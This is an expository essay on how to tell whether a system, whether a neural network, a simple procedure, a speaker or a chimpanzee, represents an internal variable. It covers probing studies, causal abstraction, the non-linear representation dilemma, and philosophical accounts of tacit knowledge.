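An untrained network can do so well because each of its units responds to the image in a different, arbitrary way. A weighted sum of enough of these responses can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In a simulation with only two quantities to recover, a random network about 100 units wide was enough for nearly perfect readings.

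Training had a clearer effect in two further tests. Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the prediction, using the positions to predict the network's activity. The positions explained 18 per cent of the variance in the trained network's activity and 2 per cent in the untrained network's. They also trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on another. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. Training had evidently organised some of the activity around position in a way that partly carried over to the new style.

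It is less clear that any of this activity represented depth. The drawings show depth by shifting an object's position in the picture, so a probe could recover depth from that position, which is a proximal property.

### Networks that learn colour constancy

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, trained networks on a task close to the human one. They used computer graphics to make images of an object floating in a simple room with six coloured patches on the back wall. Each object had one of 2,115 shapes and the surface reflectance of one of 1,600 Munsell chips, a standard collection of colour samples. The light was one of 279 natural illuminations (278 in the paper's abstract). For each point in an image, the network received three numbers corresponding to the responses of the three types of human cone.

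The networks had to pick which of the 1,600 chips matched the object's surface, and training rewarded only the correct chip. They did not have to report the light. But changing the light often altered the colour reaching the eye by more than the difference between neighbouring chips, so a network that did not correct for the light would have made many mistakes.

DeepCC, the network that Flachot and colleagues studied most closely, has five layers before its output. It chose the correct chip for 76 per cent of images with new shapes and lights. Guessing would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. An identical network trained under a single light scored 86 per cent under that light, but its median accuracy fell to zero under four new lights.

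Flachot and colleagues then changed the room to find out which cues DeepCC relied on. In the ordinary room, its median accuracy under the four new lights was 75 per cent. Removing the patches on the wall reduced this to 40 per cent, and giving the patches the colours they would have under a different light reduced it to 25 per cent. When they cut out the object and pasted it into a room under neutral light, accuracy fell to zero, and the errors were about as large as those of the network trained under only one light. Larger networks did almost as well without the patches as with them, but they too failed when the object was pasted into the neutrally lit room.

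The networks clearly relied on the background to correct for the light on the object. Flachot and colleagues describe DeepCC as misled into attributing neutral light to the pasted object. But a network that compared the object with its surroundings, without estimating the light, would make the same mistake.

Flachot and colleagues also compared DeepCC with a single correction for the whole scene. They took the true colour of the illumination and divided each of the three cone responses in the image by the corresponding value for the light. This left a median colour error of 2.9, on a scale where neighbouring chips typically differ by 7.3. DeepCC's median error was zero. They conclude that the network found a better strategy than one correction for the whole scene, since light reflected between surfaces makes the illumination vary from place to place. But the comparison is weaker evidence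 against a single estimate of the light for the whole room than it seems, because DeepCC had to choose a chip, and any correct choice counted as an error of zero. An error of 2.9 is less than half the usual distance between chips, so choosing the nearest chip would often have removed it.

To see how constancy developed inside DeepCC, they trained a linear probe on each layer to identify the surface. They scored the probes with an index,

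1 − (colour error) / (colour shift caused by the light),

which is 1 for a correct answer and about 0 if the probe makes no allowance for the light. The index rose steadily from the first layer to the last. All the information was already in the image, so this is a clear case of processing that makes information about reflectance easier to use.

None of the probes tested whether illumination can be read from the networks' internal states, though the images' lighting labels would allow someone to train a probe for it. If such a probe succeeded, it would also have to be run on an untrained network and on the one trained under a single light, because the coloured patches in the image already carry information about the illumination.

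The experiments show that networks can succeed at the same task with different internal organisation. In one layer of DeepCC, the similarities between surface colours matched the arrangement of the Munsell chips by hue, lightness and strength of colour, with 91 per cent of the variance explained. The match was much weaker in an untrained copy. In the other trained networks, the variance explained never exceeded 53 per cent, although they classified the surfaces more accurately than DeepCC.

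### Illumination and depth in current vision models

Bianco (2025), in *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, trained linear probes to estimate the colour of the light in 568 photographs from the activity of several general-purpose vision networks. Each colour is a set of three numbers, which define a direction in space, and the error is the angle between the estimated and true directions.

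DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, had a median error between 2.6 and 2.8 degrees, depending on the size of the network. Networks of similar design trained with labelled images had median errors between 2.3 and 2.7 degrees. Simple methods that calculate the light from image statistics had errors between 2.6 and 2.9 degrees, and most of the networks built for the task had errors below 2.1 degrees.

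A probe can therefore read the colour of the light from these models, but mostly not much more accurately than it can be predicted from simple image statistics. The probe might be relying on similar statistics preserved in the network's activity. Some of the networks trained with labels gave better results, which suggests that their activity contains more information than these statistics do. Comparing them with untrained networks would help to show how much of that extra information came from training.

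Depth raises the same difficulty even in a network trained to measure it. *Diagnosing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) examined a network that estimates depth from stripes projected onto an object. Linear probes had an average error score 2.82 times lower for the object's edges than for depth, and the gap narrowed in the later layers, where the network produces its answer. The paper concludes that the network relies on shape more than on the stripes. This may be right, but the two scores are hard to compare because a map of edges is usually blank over most of the image, so a probe can predict most of it correctly with little information.

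In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) used a stricter test for another property of a three-dimensional scene, the direction from which a camera views two objects. He rendered pairs of spheres from many positions, adjusting the camera so that the spheres' centres always fell on the same two points of the image. A probe could not find the direction from those points, but the spheres' sizes, shading and shadows still varied with the direction.

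Ding trained linear probes on eight vision models. For comparison, he trained a small neural network that received only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows. Both methods were accurate to within a few degrees for camera positions similar to those used in training, so the probes' accuracy at those positions was no evidence that the models represented anything beyond these measurements. For positions well outside the training range, the probes' average error was between 6 and 8 degrees for seven of the models and 22 degrees for the eighth, while the small network's error rose to 63 degrees. Guessing would give an error of 90 degrees.

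This is much better evidence than a high score on familiar positions because it rules out a specific alternative. But the models might still preserve some other feature of the image, such as the shading, that keeps varying with direction in the same way outside the training range. Ding also found that the probes did not extrapolate for shapes whose visible cues changed with the camera's height, which suggests that their success depended on which cues were available.

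### Information in the two lightness procedures

Procedures A and B both pass the test of carrying information about illumination. In scenes whose brightest surface is white, a linear probe could recover the illumination exactly from A's intermediate value, with a weight of 1, or from B's highest luminance, with a weight of about 1.11. If the brightest surface were sometimes grey, the probe would make the same mistakes for both procedures, because the two values differ only by a constant factor.

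Some values in the procedures fail the test. B's ratio for the dark grey surface is 1/3 under both 100 and 1,000 units of light. If the choice of surfaces does not depend on the light, this ratio carries no information about the light.

Stricter controls would not separate the two procedures either. A's value and B's value are both constant across scenes with the same highest luminance, so shuffling the illumination labels among those scenes would not affect a probe of either value. Anything a probe could read from A's "illumination", it could also read from B's highest luminance.

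## Whether the system uses the state, and whether the description is contrived

A state can carry information that the rest of the system never uses. Suppose a programmer adds a line to procedure B that divides the highest luminance by 0.9 and stores the result, and no later line uses that result. For the white and dark grey surfaces under 100 units of light, the stored value is 100. A probe could read the illumination from this value as accurately as from procedure A's intermediate value, but B's judgement doesn't depend on the stored value.

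An experimenter can reveal the difference by overwriting the two values, but not by watching the programs run, because the values rise and fall together. If she replaces A's 100 with 50, A divides 30 by 50 and returns a reflectance of 0.6 for the dark grey surface instead of 0.3. B still returns 0.3 after the same change to its spare 100.

An intervention means setting an internal variable to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. To show that a system uses the variable as a value for illumination, the intervention must have the effect that a change in illumination should have. Doubling A's value to 200 should halve the reflectance, since a surface with the same luminance under twice the light is half as reflective. A does return 30 / 200 = 0.15. If the intervention only made the program crash, it would show that the program depends on the variable, but not that it uses the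 variable as a value for illumination.

### Causal abstraction

An experimenter studying a large network needs a way to specify which interventions should have which effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) provides one by treating both the system and the algorithm it supposedly runs as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value, usually from the values of other variables. Running the model means applying the rules in order, starting from the inputs. An intervention replaces one or more rules, in the simplest case with a constant.

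Let L be the detailed model of the system and H the simpler algorithm. The experimenter needs a translation τ from states of L to states of H, and a translation ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system if, for every intervention i in a specified set,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

She can intervene on the system, run it and translate the result, or she can make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm and run that. Both methods must produce the same state. This requirement covers what would happen under each intervention as well as what normally happens.

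In the most direct kind of abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of variables in the system. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to illustrate this. Part of it checks whether two numbers, x₃ and x₄, are equal. One unit computes x₃ − x₄ and another computes x₄ − x₃, and each replaces a negative result with zero. If the numbers are equal, both units are at zero, and otherwise exactly one of them is positive. The two units together correspond to one variable of the algorithm, which is "yes" when their activities are equal. An experimenter can set this variable to "yes" by giving both units the same activity.

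### Two circuits for one task

The network's task comes from psychology. A child or an animal sees two pairs of items and judges whether the relation within the first pair is the same as the relation within the second. The answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

Let match(x, y) be 1 if x and y are the same and 0 if they differ. Circuit M takes four items, A1 to A4, each of which is 0 or 1, and computes

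B1 = match(A1, A2)

B2 = match(A3, A4)

C = match(B1, B2).

Circuit M* has the same inputs and gives the same output, but it computes

D1 = match(A1, A2)

D2 = match(match(A1, A2), match(A3, A4))

C = D2.

M* computes D2 from all four items in a single step, as if by looking it up in a sixteen-row table. M* has no variable for whether items 3 and 4 match.

On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the first two items match and the last two do not. In M, B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. In M*, D1 is 1, D2 is 0 and C is 0. The missing answer can still be recovered from M* by computing

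match(D1, D2) = match(1, 0) = 0,

which is the value of B2. This works for all inputs. D2 is 1 when the second answer agrees with the first, so in that case the second answer equals D1. When D2 is 0, the second answer is the opposite of D1.

An experimenter can also intervene on the recovered variable, but she has to change a rule rather than set one number. Suppose she sets B2 to 1 in circuit M. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the output changes to match(1, 1) = 1. On the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, where neither pair matches, it changes to match(0, 1) = 0. Holding D2 at 1 in M* gives an output of 1 in both cases, which is wrong for the second. If she instead replaces D2's rule with one that copies D1, M* gives 1 for the first set of inputs and 0 for the second, as M does.

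D1 carries the answer for items 1 and 2, but the output doesn't depend on it, because D2 is computed directly from the items. In circuit M, overwriting B1 with 0 changes the output for 1, 1, 0, 1 from 0 to 1. In M*, overwriting D1 with 0 changes nothing downstream. To get the same effect as in M, the experimenter also has to give D2 a new rule that makes it 1 when items 3 and 4 differ.

With such combined operations, every intervention on M has a counterpart in M*, and M meets the definition of an abstraction of M*. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the strong intuition that M* still isn't running algorithm M. They therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, and leave open which class is suitable.

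### Why some translation is needed

Forbidding translation altogether would be too strict. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work, from 2024, on a neural network that had learned the task with the two pairs. The researchers could not match the variables of circuit M to groups of units, but they succeeded after rotating the space of the network's activity.

If a layer has two units, its activity is a point on a plane, with one axis for each unit. Rotating the space means choosing new axes, each of which is a weighted sum of the units. Suppose a task requires two answers, p and q, and the units' activities are p + q and q − p. Each unit mixes the two answers, but half the sum of the activities is q, and half the difference is p. Apart from a change of scale, these new axes are the old ones turned by 45 degrees. When p is 1 and q is 0, the activities are 1 and −1. To change q to 1 and leave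 p alone, an experimenter would set the units to 2 and 0.

Training often spreads information across units in this way, so an experimenter who considered only single units or separate groups of units would miss variables that the network uses.

To test whether a network fits an algorithm, researchers transplant values from one run to another. Suppose a network receives the items 1, 1, 0, 1 in one run and 1, 0, 1, 1 in another. The last two items match only in the second run. The researchers copy the part of the activity that supposedly corresponds to B2 from the second run into the first. If the network works like M, its answer in the first run should change from "no" to "yes". The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such transplants that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. With two possible answers, guessing would score about 50 per cent.

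### The triviality problem

Philosophers faced a similar problem about which translations to permit long before anyone could test networks in this way. On early accounts, a physical system runs a program if its physical states can be mapped to the program's states so that the physical changes follow the program's steps. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that these accounts make running a program trivial.

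A stone warming in the sun illustrates the difficulty. We can label its state at 20 degrees "the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1", at 21 degrees "B1 is 1", at 22 degrees "B2 is 0" and at 23 degrees "C is 0". As the stone warms, it then passes through the states of circuit M in the right order. With other labels, the same warming would match a different program.

David Chalmers replied that the physical system must also have the right causal structure. The state of a computation usually has several components. On his account, each must correspond to a separate part of the system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do, even in cases that never arise. If item 4 were 0 instead of 1, circuit M's output would be 1. No part of the stone stands for item 4, so the stone has no corresponding part to change that would lead to "C is 1" at 23 degrees.

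Causal abstraction is a more precise version of Chalmers's requirement, so it might seem to have solved the problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it has not, unless researchers restrict the translations. If an experimenter may translate each layer's activity by any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

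1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could in principle number them one by one. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, there is some activity that leads the network to give it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
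5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though not always true. They prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second assumption before training if their activities are exact real numbers. The third assumption can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly every word in their vocabulary.

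The result is this general because the proof first relabels the activity of a layer so that each new variable alone identifies the whole input. This is possible because the inputs are countable, so each one can have its own real number. Any variable of the algorithm can then be worked out from any one of the new variables.

Transplanting one of these variables from another run creates a combination of values that no input produces. The prover can choose which network activity each such combination stands for, as long as no two combinations share an activity. She works out what the algorithm would answer after the transplant and picks an activity from which the network gives that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activity exists. The network then responds to every intervention exactly as the algorithm would, but only because the prover used the algorithm to construct the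 translation.

### Translations that do the task themselves

The theorem proves that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained translations of different complexity and measured how well the transplants worked. The simplest used the network's units unchanged, others rotated the activity, and the most complex were reversible neural networks.

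They first tested a small network that had learned the task with the two pairs almost perfectly. With rotations, an algorithm that computes both answers, as circuit M does, fitted the earlier layers much better than the third. With a complex translation, it fitted all the layers nearly perfectly. The layer where a variable seems to disappear can therefore depend on which translation the experimenter chooses. Their most complex translation still scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random connections.

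The algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer directly did not fit. Its score stayed near 50 per cent under every kind of translation. Further experiments suggested that the first item's identity was present in the activity, and Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their translation. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning such translations as a general finding, but the complex translations worked well for the other algorithms.

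Sutter and colleagues also tested language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the second half of the sentence repeats the first name or the second. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and only the larger ones learned the task. But with a complex translation, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size. It also fitted the small trained models that never learned the task, though less well.

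These cases are more worrying for the method because they lie outside the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. A model that cannot identify who received the mango has no algorithm for doing it, so the ability must have come from the translation. A powerful probe causes the same problem when it itself computes a quantity that it is supposed to find in the model.

A further experiment supports this interpretation. Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, and its score was low. Training had fitted the translation to produce the right answers for particular names, but had not identified which part of the activity records the order of names in general.

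### Linear translations

The obvious remedy is to permit only linear translations, such as rotations, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. B2 then cannot be recovered from circuit M*. B2 must be 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and 0 when they differ. For any weighted sum of D1 and D2, with or without a constant, the values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the values for (0, 1) and (1, 0). For B2, the first total is 2 and the second is 0, so B2 cannot be a weighted sum of D1 and D2.

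Some experimental evidence also supports this restriction. The largest of the language models began to learn the task with the names only after about 3,000 steps of training. Complex translations fitted it nearly perfectly throughout training, even before then. The fit of linear translations improved roughly as the model's own performance did, as one would expect if they were detecting something in the model. However, they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear translation may do part of the task.

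Networks don't have to store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of the activity records which symbol occurred and its magnitude records the symbol's position in the sequence. They know of no case in which a large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues, however, think there is strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. They still find the linear assumption intuitively appealing, but admit that they cannot justify the intuition formally.

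A linear restriction would also give odd results in vision. The horizon procedure uses the tangent of the angle down to an object's base, which was 0.16 at 10 metres. Distance is the eye height, 1.6 metres, divided by this tangent. Suppose the experimenter lowers the tangent to 0.08, as if the object were 20 metres away, and leaves the angle up to its top unchanged, with a tangent of 0.08. The procedure then returns a height of 1.6 × (1 + 0.08 / 0.08), or 3.2 metres. A procedure that calculates distance first gives the same height when she changes its distance to 20 metres: 20 × 0.08 + 1.6 = 3.2. The tangent's correspondence to distance is simple and reliable, and it should hardly matter to whether the tangent represents distance that the relation involves division and so isn't linear.

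### Natural vehicles and independently fixed content

We could also require that the vehicles be natural parts of the system and not contrived combinations of its variables. This fits the intuition about M*, where changing B2 requires rewriting a rule. Geiger and colleagues note that the vehicle in such a case would have to be more abstract than a set of points in the circuit's activity space. They describe it in terms of the operations that put the circuit into the relevant state.

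It is hard to say what makes a part natural. Single units seem natural to an engineer, but the trained network fitted circuit M only when the researchers considered weighted sums of units. A combination that later layers use is more plausibly a real part of the system than one that only the experimenter computes. On this view, whether a part is natural depends on how the rest of the network works, so an experimenter cannot settle the question by inspecting the layer alone.

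Some philosophers propose that what a state represents is determined independently of its causal role, for example by its history or its relation to the environment. If we already knew that a state represented whether two faces have the same expression, we could reject any translation that treated it as something else. This would rule out many contrived descriptions, but we would need to know what the state represents before translating it, and the translation was meant to help us find that out.

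Geiger and colleagues discuss the opposite approach, in which an internal state gets its content from the role of the corresponding variable in the algorithm. They take the contents of the inputs and outputs as given. B2 represents sameness of expression because it depends on the two faces in the right way and affects the answer accordingly. But if every network implements every algorithm for its task, this approach gives the same network an unlimited number of incompatible contents, so it needs some other restriction to choose the algorithm.

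### Prediction of new behaviour

Geiger and colleagues accept contrived implementations as implementations in a minimal sense, because an experimenter with the right translation can control the system exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such implementation explains the system's behaviour. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further learning.

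The translations in the theorem clearly fail this test, because whoever constructs one must already know what the algorithm would answer in every case it covers. The failure with new names was a practical example. Geiger and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which variables located by linear translation helped predict whether a language model would succeed on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model judged whether a price lies between two others, and an altered version gave the prices in a different currency.

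Further learning could distinguish a child who works like M from one who works like M*, even if the two had behaved identically until then. Suppose each child has to learn that two unfamiliar symbols count as the same, and sees them only as the second pair, next to a first pair that matches. The child who works like M needs to learn a new case for B2, and will then also answer correctly when the first pair doesn't match. The child who works like M* learns a new row of the table for D2, but still lacks the row for a first pair that doesn't match.

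### Orbits without force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used further learning as a test in physics. Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, without a concept of gravitational force. Newton's law gives the size of the force between a planet and the sun as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law explains the orbits and also applies to much else. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict orbits would have acquired anything like it.

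Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets at regular intervals in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in systems it had not seen with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on small amounts of data about other quantities and examined how it filled in the rest. Many rules fit a small set of examples, so the rule a learner settles on shows its inductive bias, or what it tends to generalise by. A network that already worked with masses, positions and velocities should generalise by these, but the transformer often gave similar answers for systems in very different physical states and different answers for systems in similar states.

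The results for force were equally poor. Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points badly. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to find the formula that best fit its predictions. The program found a different formula in each of five samples. None was Newton's law, and in three the force did not depend on distance. For comparison, they ran the program on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions and based each prediction on the two most similar known cases. The program recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

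The sun's gravity accelerates light and heavy planets equally, so a planet's orbit gives the transformer almost no information about the planet's mass, which is needed to calculate the force. Vafa and colleagues largely avoided this problem. In the first force test, they rescaled the forces within each orbit so that the planet's mass made no difference. In the second, they included two known values from each test orbit in the training data, leaving only the distance to vary. Simulated systems of two bodies with similar masses gave no better results.

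A network can therefore predict orbits almost perfectly without generalising by force. It is less certain that the network contains no variable for force. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 follow-up, describes the finding as a failure of gravitational forces to emerge in the network's internal representations, and treats the reason for the failure as unclear. But Vafa and colleagues studied how the network learns and deliberately did not look for variables inside it, so it might have a variable for force that the further training did not use. Their results are strong evidence that the network does not generalise using Newton's law, but weaker evidence that nothing inside it varies with force.

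The same method can sometimes show what a network bases its generalisations on instead. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the moves of the board game Othello. These networks nearly always chose legal moves, but they did not reliably generalise based on the positions of the pieces. They were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained one of the networks to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves, which was enough for the original task of choosing a legal move.

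### Interventions on the two lightness procedures

Procedure A's intermediate value passes the test of use. Changing it from 100 to 50 doubles the reflectance that A assigns to the dark grey surface, as halving the estimated light should. The highest luminance in procedure B passes as well. For the same surfaces it is 90, and if the experimenter changes it to 45, B returns

0.9 × 30 / 45 = 0.6,

which is A's answer after the corresponding change. In general, setting A's value to any number has the same effect as setting B's highest luminance to 0.9 times that number. B therefore implements an algorithm that takes the luminances, finds an "illumination" and divides by it, although no line of B calculates one.

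None of the proposed restrictions on vehicles or translations excludes this. Multiplying by 0.9 is linear, and B's highest luminance is a single number stored in one place, so it is as natural a vehicle as A's value. Causal role doesn't decide between the two contents either. If B's 90 has the content "illumination" because of its role in A's algorithm, then A's 100 could have the content "highest luminance", in different units, because of its role in B's. The causal role test does exclude the spare value that B stored and never read.

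Behaviour in new scenes cannot distinguish the procedures, because they agree on every scene. Further learning can at least show how a learner would generalise from each. Suppose a learner with access to A's value has to switch on a lamp whenever the illumination is below 80 units, and all its training scenes contain a white surface. It can learn to switch on the lamp when A's value is below 80. A learner with access to B's highest luminance can use a threshold of 72. In a scene under 100 units of light whose brightest surface has a reflectance of 0.45, A's value is 50 and B's is 45, so both learners switch on the lamp although there is enough light. Both have generalised by the highest luminance. A's value could still be an estimate of the light, because an estimate based on the brightest surface would be wrong in a scene with no white surface.

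## Whether one state serves many uses

Linguists have a problem much like telling procedures A and B apart. Two sets of grammatical rules may allow exactly the same sentences, and a linguist may still want to claim that speakers use only one of them.

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two schools in Denmark where boys learn English, one using an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin and the other a modern grammar. The boys all end up speaking alike. Their speech fits both grammars, because both describe it correctly, but each grammar guides only the boys who learned it. Native speakers' English also fits both grammars, much as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. But neither grammar guides them, since on Quine's strict definition a rule guides only people who know it and can state it.

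By that definition, no rule about illumination guides anybody's vision. Noam Chomsky and his followers proposed an intermediate case, in which native speakers have one of the grammars implicitly in mind. Quine accepted that this was possible but asked what evidence could favour one grammar over the other. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Asking speakers which division is real would not help, because the linguists have not yet explained what the question means. Quine thought the evidence would have to be some further difference in how speakers are disposed to behave, such as which transformations of a sentence they accept.

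### A language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans described evidence of this kind in 1981, using a toy language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The name a stands for John and b for Harry, while F means "is bald" and G means "is happy", so Fa means that John is bald.

One speaker might know the language as a list of 100 sentences and their meanings. Another might know the meanings of the 20 words and a rule for combining them. The two speakers understand the same sentences, but they should differ in how they learn new ones. If a teacher introduces a new name, k, by explaining that Fk means that Kate is bald, the word speaker can work out who k refers to and will understand the other nine sentences containing k. The list speaker has to learn those nine separately.

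The two speakers should also forget differently. If the word speaker forgets what "a" means, she stops understanding ten sentences at once. The list speaker could lose any ten, and if he lost ten at random, the chance that they would be exactly the ten containing some one word is about 1 in 870 billion.

Evans concluded that tacitly knowing a theory of meaning consists in having a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom in the theory. The word speaker has a single disposition for *a*, which helps her understand ten sentences.

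Evans denied that such a state is a belief. A rat that has been sick after eating a food will avoid it, and its state has no other effect. A person who believes that the food is poisonous may avoid it, warn her family, give it to an enemy or take small daily doses to build up resistance. According to Evans, tacit knowledge of a language is more like the rat's state, because it is used only for speaking and understanding it. "Many uses" can therefore mean many outputs within one task or contributions to many different projects. If a value for the light affected the judged shade of every surface in a scene and nothing else, it would have many uses only in the first sense.

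### A common cause of the right kind

In 1987 Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a requirement. If a theory derives the meanings of several sentences from one axiom, a single state of the speaker must be a common cause of her understanding all those sentences. In the chapter *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), Miller calls this the mirror constraint, because the causes in the speaker must mirror the derivations in the theory.

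Davies saw that not every common cause of several abilities is the right kind. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts his example of a speaker who stores 100 sentence meanings separately in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. Each row and each column has its own supply of nutrients, which the cells need to keep their contents. If the supply to row a fails, the speaker loses the ten sentences about John. She seems to have forgotten a word, although she had only stored the meanings of whole sentences. The supply is a common cause of ten abilities, but it would preserve the cells' contents whatever they were.

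Davies therefore added evidence about revision. Suppose the speaker discovers that "a" stands for Bill, not John. The word speaker makes one change, which correctly updates her understanding of ten sentences. In the grid, someone would have to rewrite ten cells. No change in the nutrients could do this, because a nutrient failure can only erase a meaning, not replace it with another.

Revision can also reveal a finer difference. A third speaker might have no general rule for combining names and predicates, and instead know separately what each predicate means when applied to the person named. She needs only 20 axioms, while the word speaker needs 21. If both learn that sentences in this language are about the past, so that Fa means that John was bald, the word speaker revises her one rule, while the third speaker has to revise her axiom for each of the ten predicates.

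*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects that somebody might invent a nutrient story for revision too, and that Davies doesn't fully explain what makes a causal process informational. One could imagine a grid whose wiring copies each correction along the row. But if the wiring replaces John with Bill in nine other sentences and leaves their predicates alone, the name already functions as something with its own meaning. Such a grid is much closer to the word speaker than the nutrient case is. The post also objects that none of this amounts to knowledge, because the speaker may have no grasp of the axioms. That seems right if knowledge requires reasons the speaker could give, but a state could represent what the name *a* stands for without being knowledge in that sense.

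Christopher Peacocke placed these facts at a level of description between two that the vision scientist David Marr had distinguished. Marr's level 1 specifies what function a system computes and why, and his level 2 gives the algorithm. Peacocke's "level 1.5" specifies the information that the algorithm draws on. The list speaker and the word speaker are the same at level 1 but differ at level 1.5. Two word speakers that draw on the same 20 meanings and the same rule would differ only at level 2 if one looked up the name first and the other looked up the predicate first.

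The two lightness procedures, A and B, are alike at level 1 because they compute the same function, but they differ at level 2 because they do the arithmetic in a different order. They also seem to be alike at level 1.5, since each uses the luminances and the assumption that the brightest surface has a reflectance of 0.9. If so, they are like the two word speakers, and A would need another source of information about the light to differ from B in the way the list speaker differs from the word speaker.

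### Three cues and four responses

Researchers who study animal minds debate a closely related question. In experiments that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one and tended to go for food that the dominant could not see. The subordinate might be working out what its rival sees, or it might be following rules about how the rival's body and any barriers are arranged.

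In *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, a chapter first published in 1996, Whiten (2011) asks how to tell the two apart. According to a comment in the online *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*, he suggests that an animal can count as representing an underlying variable if it links situations that look sufficiently different.

Suppose the subordinate responds to three cues: the dominant was facing the food when a keeper put it down, has walked past it, or keeps looking towards it. Suppose also that the subordinate can respond in four ways, by avoiding that food, going for another piece, waiting for the dominant to leave, or watching the dominant more closely. If each cue affects each response directly, there are 3 × 4 = 12 links. If the cues all affect one intermediate state, which affects all the responses, there are 3 + 4 = 7. A fifth response would add three links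 to the first arrangement and one to the second.

An intermediate state reduces the number of links only when there are several cues and several responses. With two of each, there are four links with or without the intermediate state, and with one of each, the intermediate state adds a link. We can't tell from records of how often one cue leads to one response whether anything lies between them.

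The reduction from twelve links to seven may be only a convenience for whoever draws the diagram. If each of the three cues is either present or absent, there are eight combinations. A theorist can always invent a state with eight values, one for each combination, and let it control all four responses. The diagram then has seven links, but because the state records all the cues, it allows any pattern of behaviour that twelve links would allow. The same trick helped to trivialise causal abstraction, where a single relabelled variable could identify the whole input.

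Fewer links are evidence when they restrict what the animal can do. Suppose the intermediate state is a single quantity that the cues raise by amounts a₁, a₂ and a₃, and that each response changes in proportion to it, at rates b₁ to b₄. The effect of cue i on response j is then

aᵢ × bⱼ.

If the cues act through one shared state, and walking past the food delays the subordinate twice as long as facing it does, then walking past must also have twice the effect on each of the other responses. Twelve direct links could have any strengths, so with direct links these proportions would be a coincidence. If an experimenter measures all twelve effects and finds these proportions, the shared state explains them.

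Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* treats the debate about chimpanzees partly as a question of model selection, the branch of statistics that weighs how well a model fits against how many adjustable numbers it has. One common rule, Akaike's criterion, takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, and subtracts 1 for each adjustable number. The direct model has twelve adjustable numbers. The model with a shared state has seven, but only six are independent, because doubling every a and halving every b changes nothing. The direct model therefore scores higher only if it makes the data more than e⁶, or about 400, times as probable as the shared-state model does. The rule favors models expected to predict new data accurately, and it would give no advantage to the state with eight values, which is as flexible as the cues themselves.

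An experimenter who can measure the intermediate state has a more direct test. If the cues affect a response only through the state, then once she knows the state's value, the cues should tell her nothing more about the response:

P(response | state, cue) = P(response | state).

Suppose the state is either high or low. The subordinate avoids the food 90 per cent of the time when it is high and 20 per cent when it is low. The state is high 80 per cent of the time with a certain cue and 30 per cent without it. The subordinate will then avoid the food 76 per cent of the time with the cue and 41 per cent without it. But if the experimenter looks only at occasions when the state is high, the subordinate should avoid the food 90 per cent of the time with or without the cue. If nothing else connects the responses, they should also be independent of one another when the state is held fixed.

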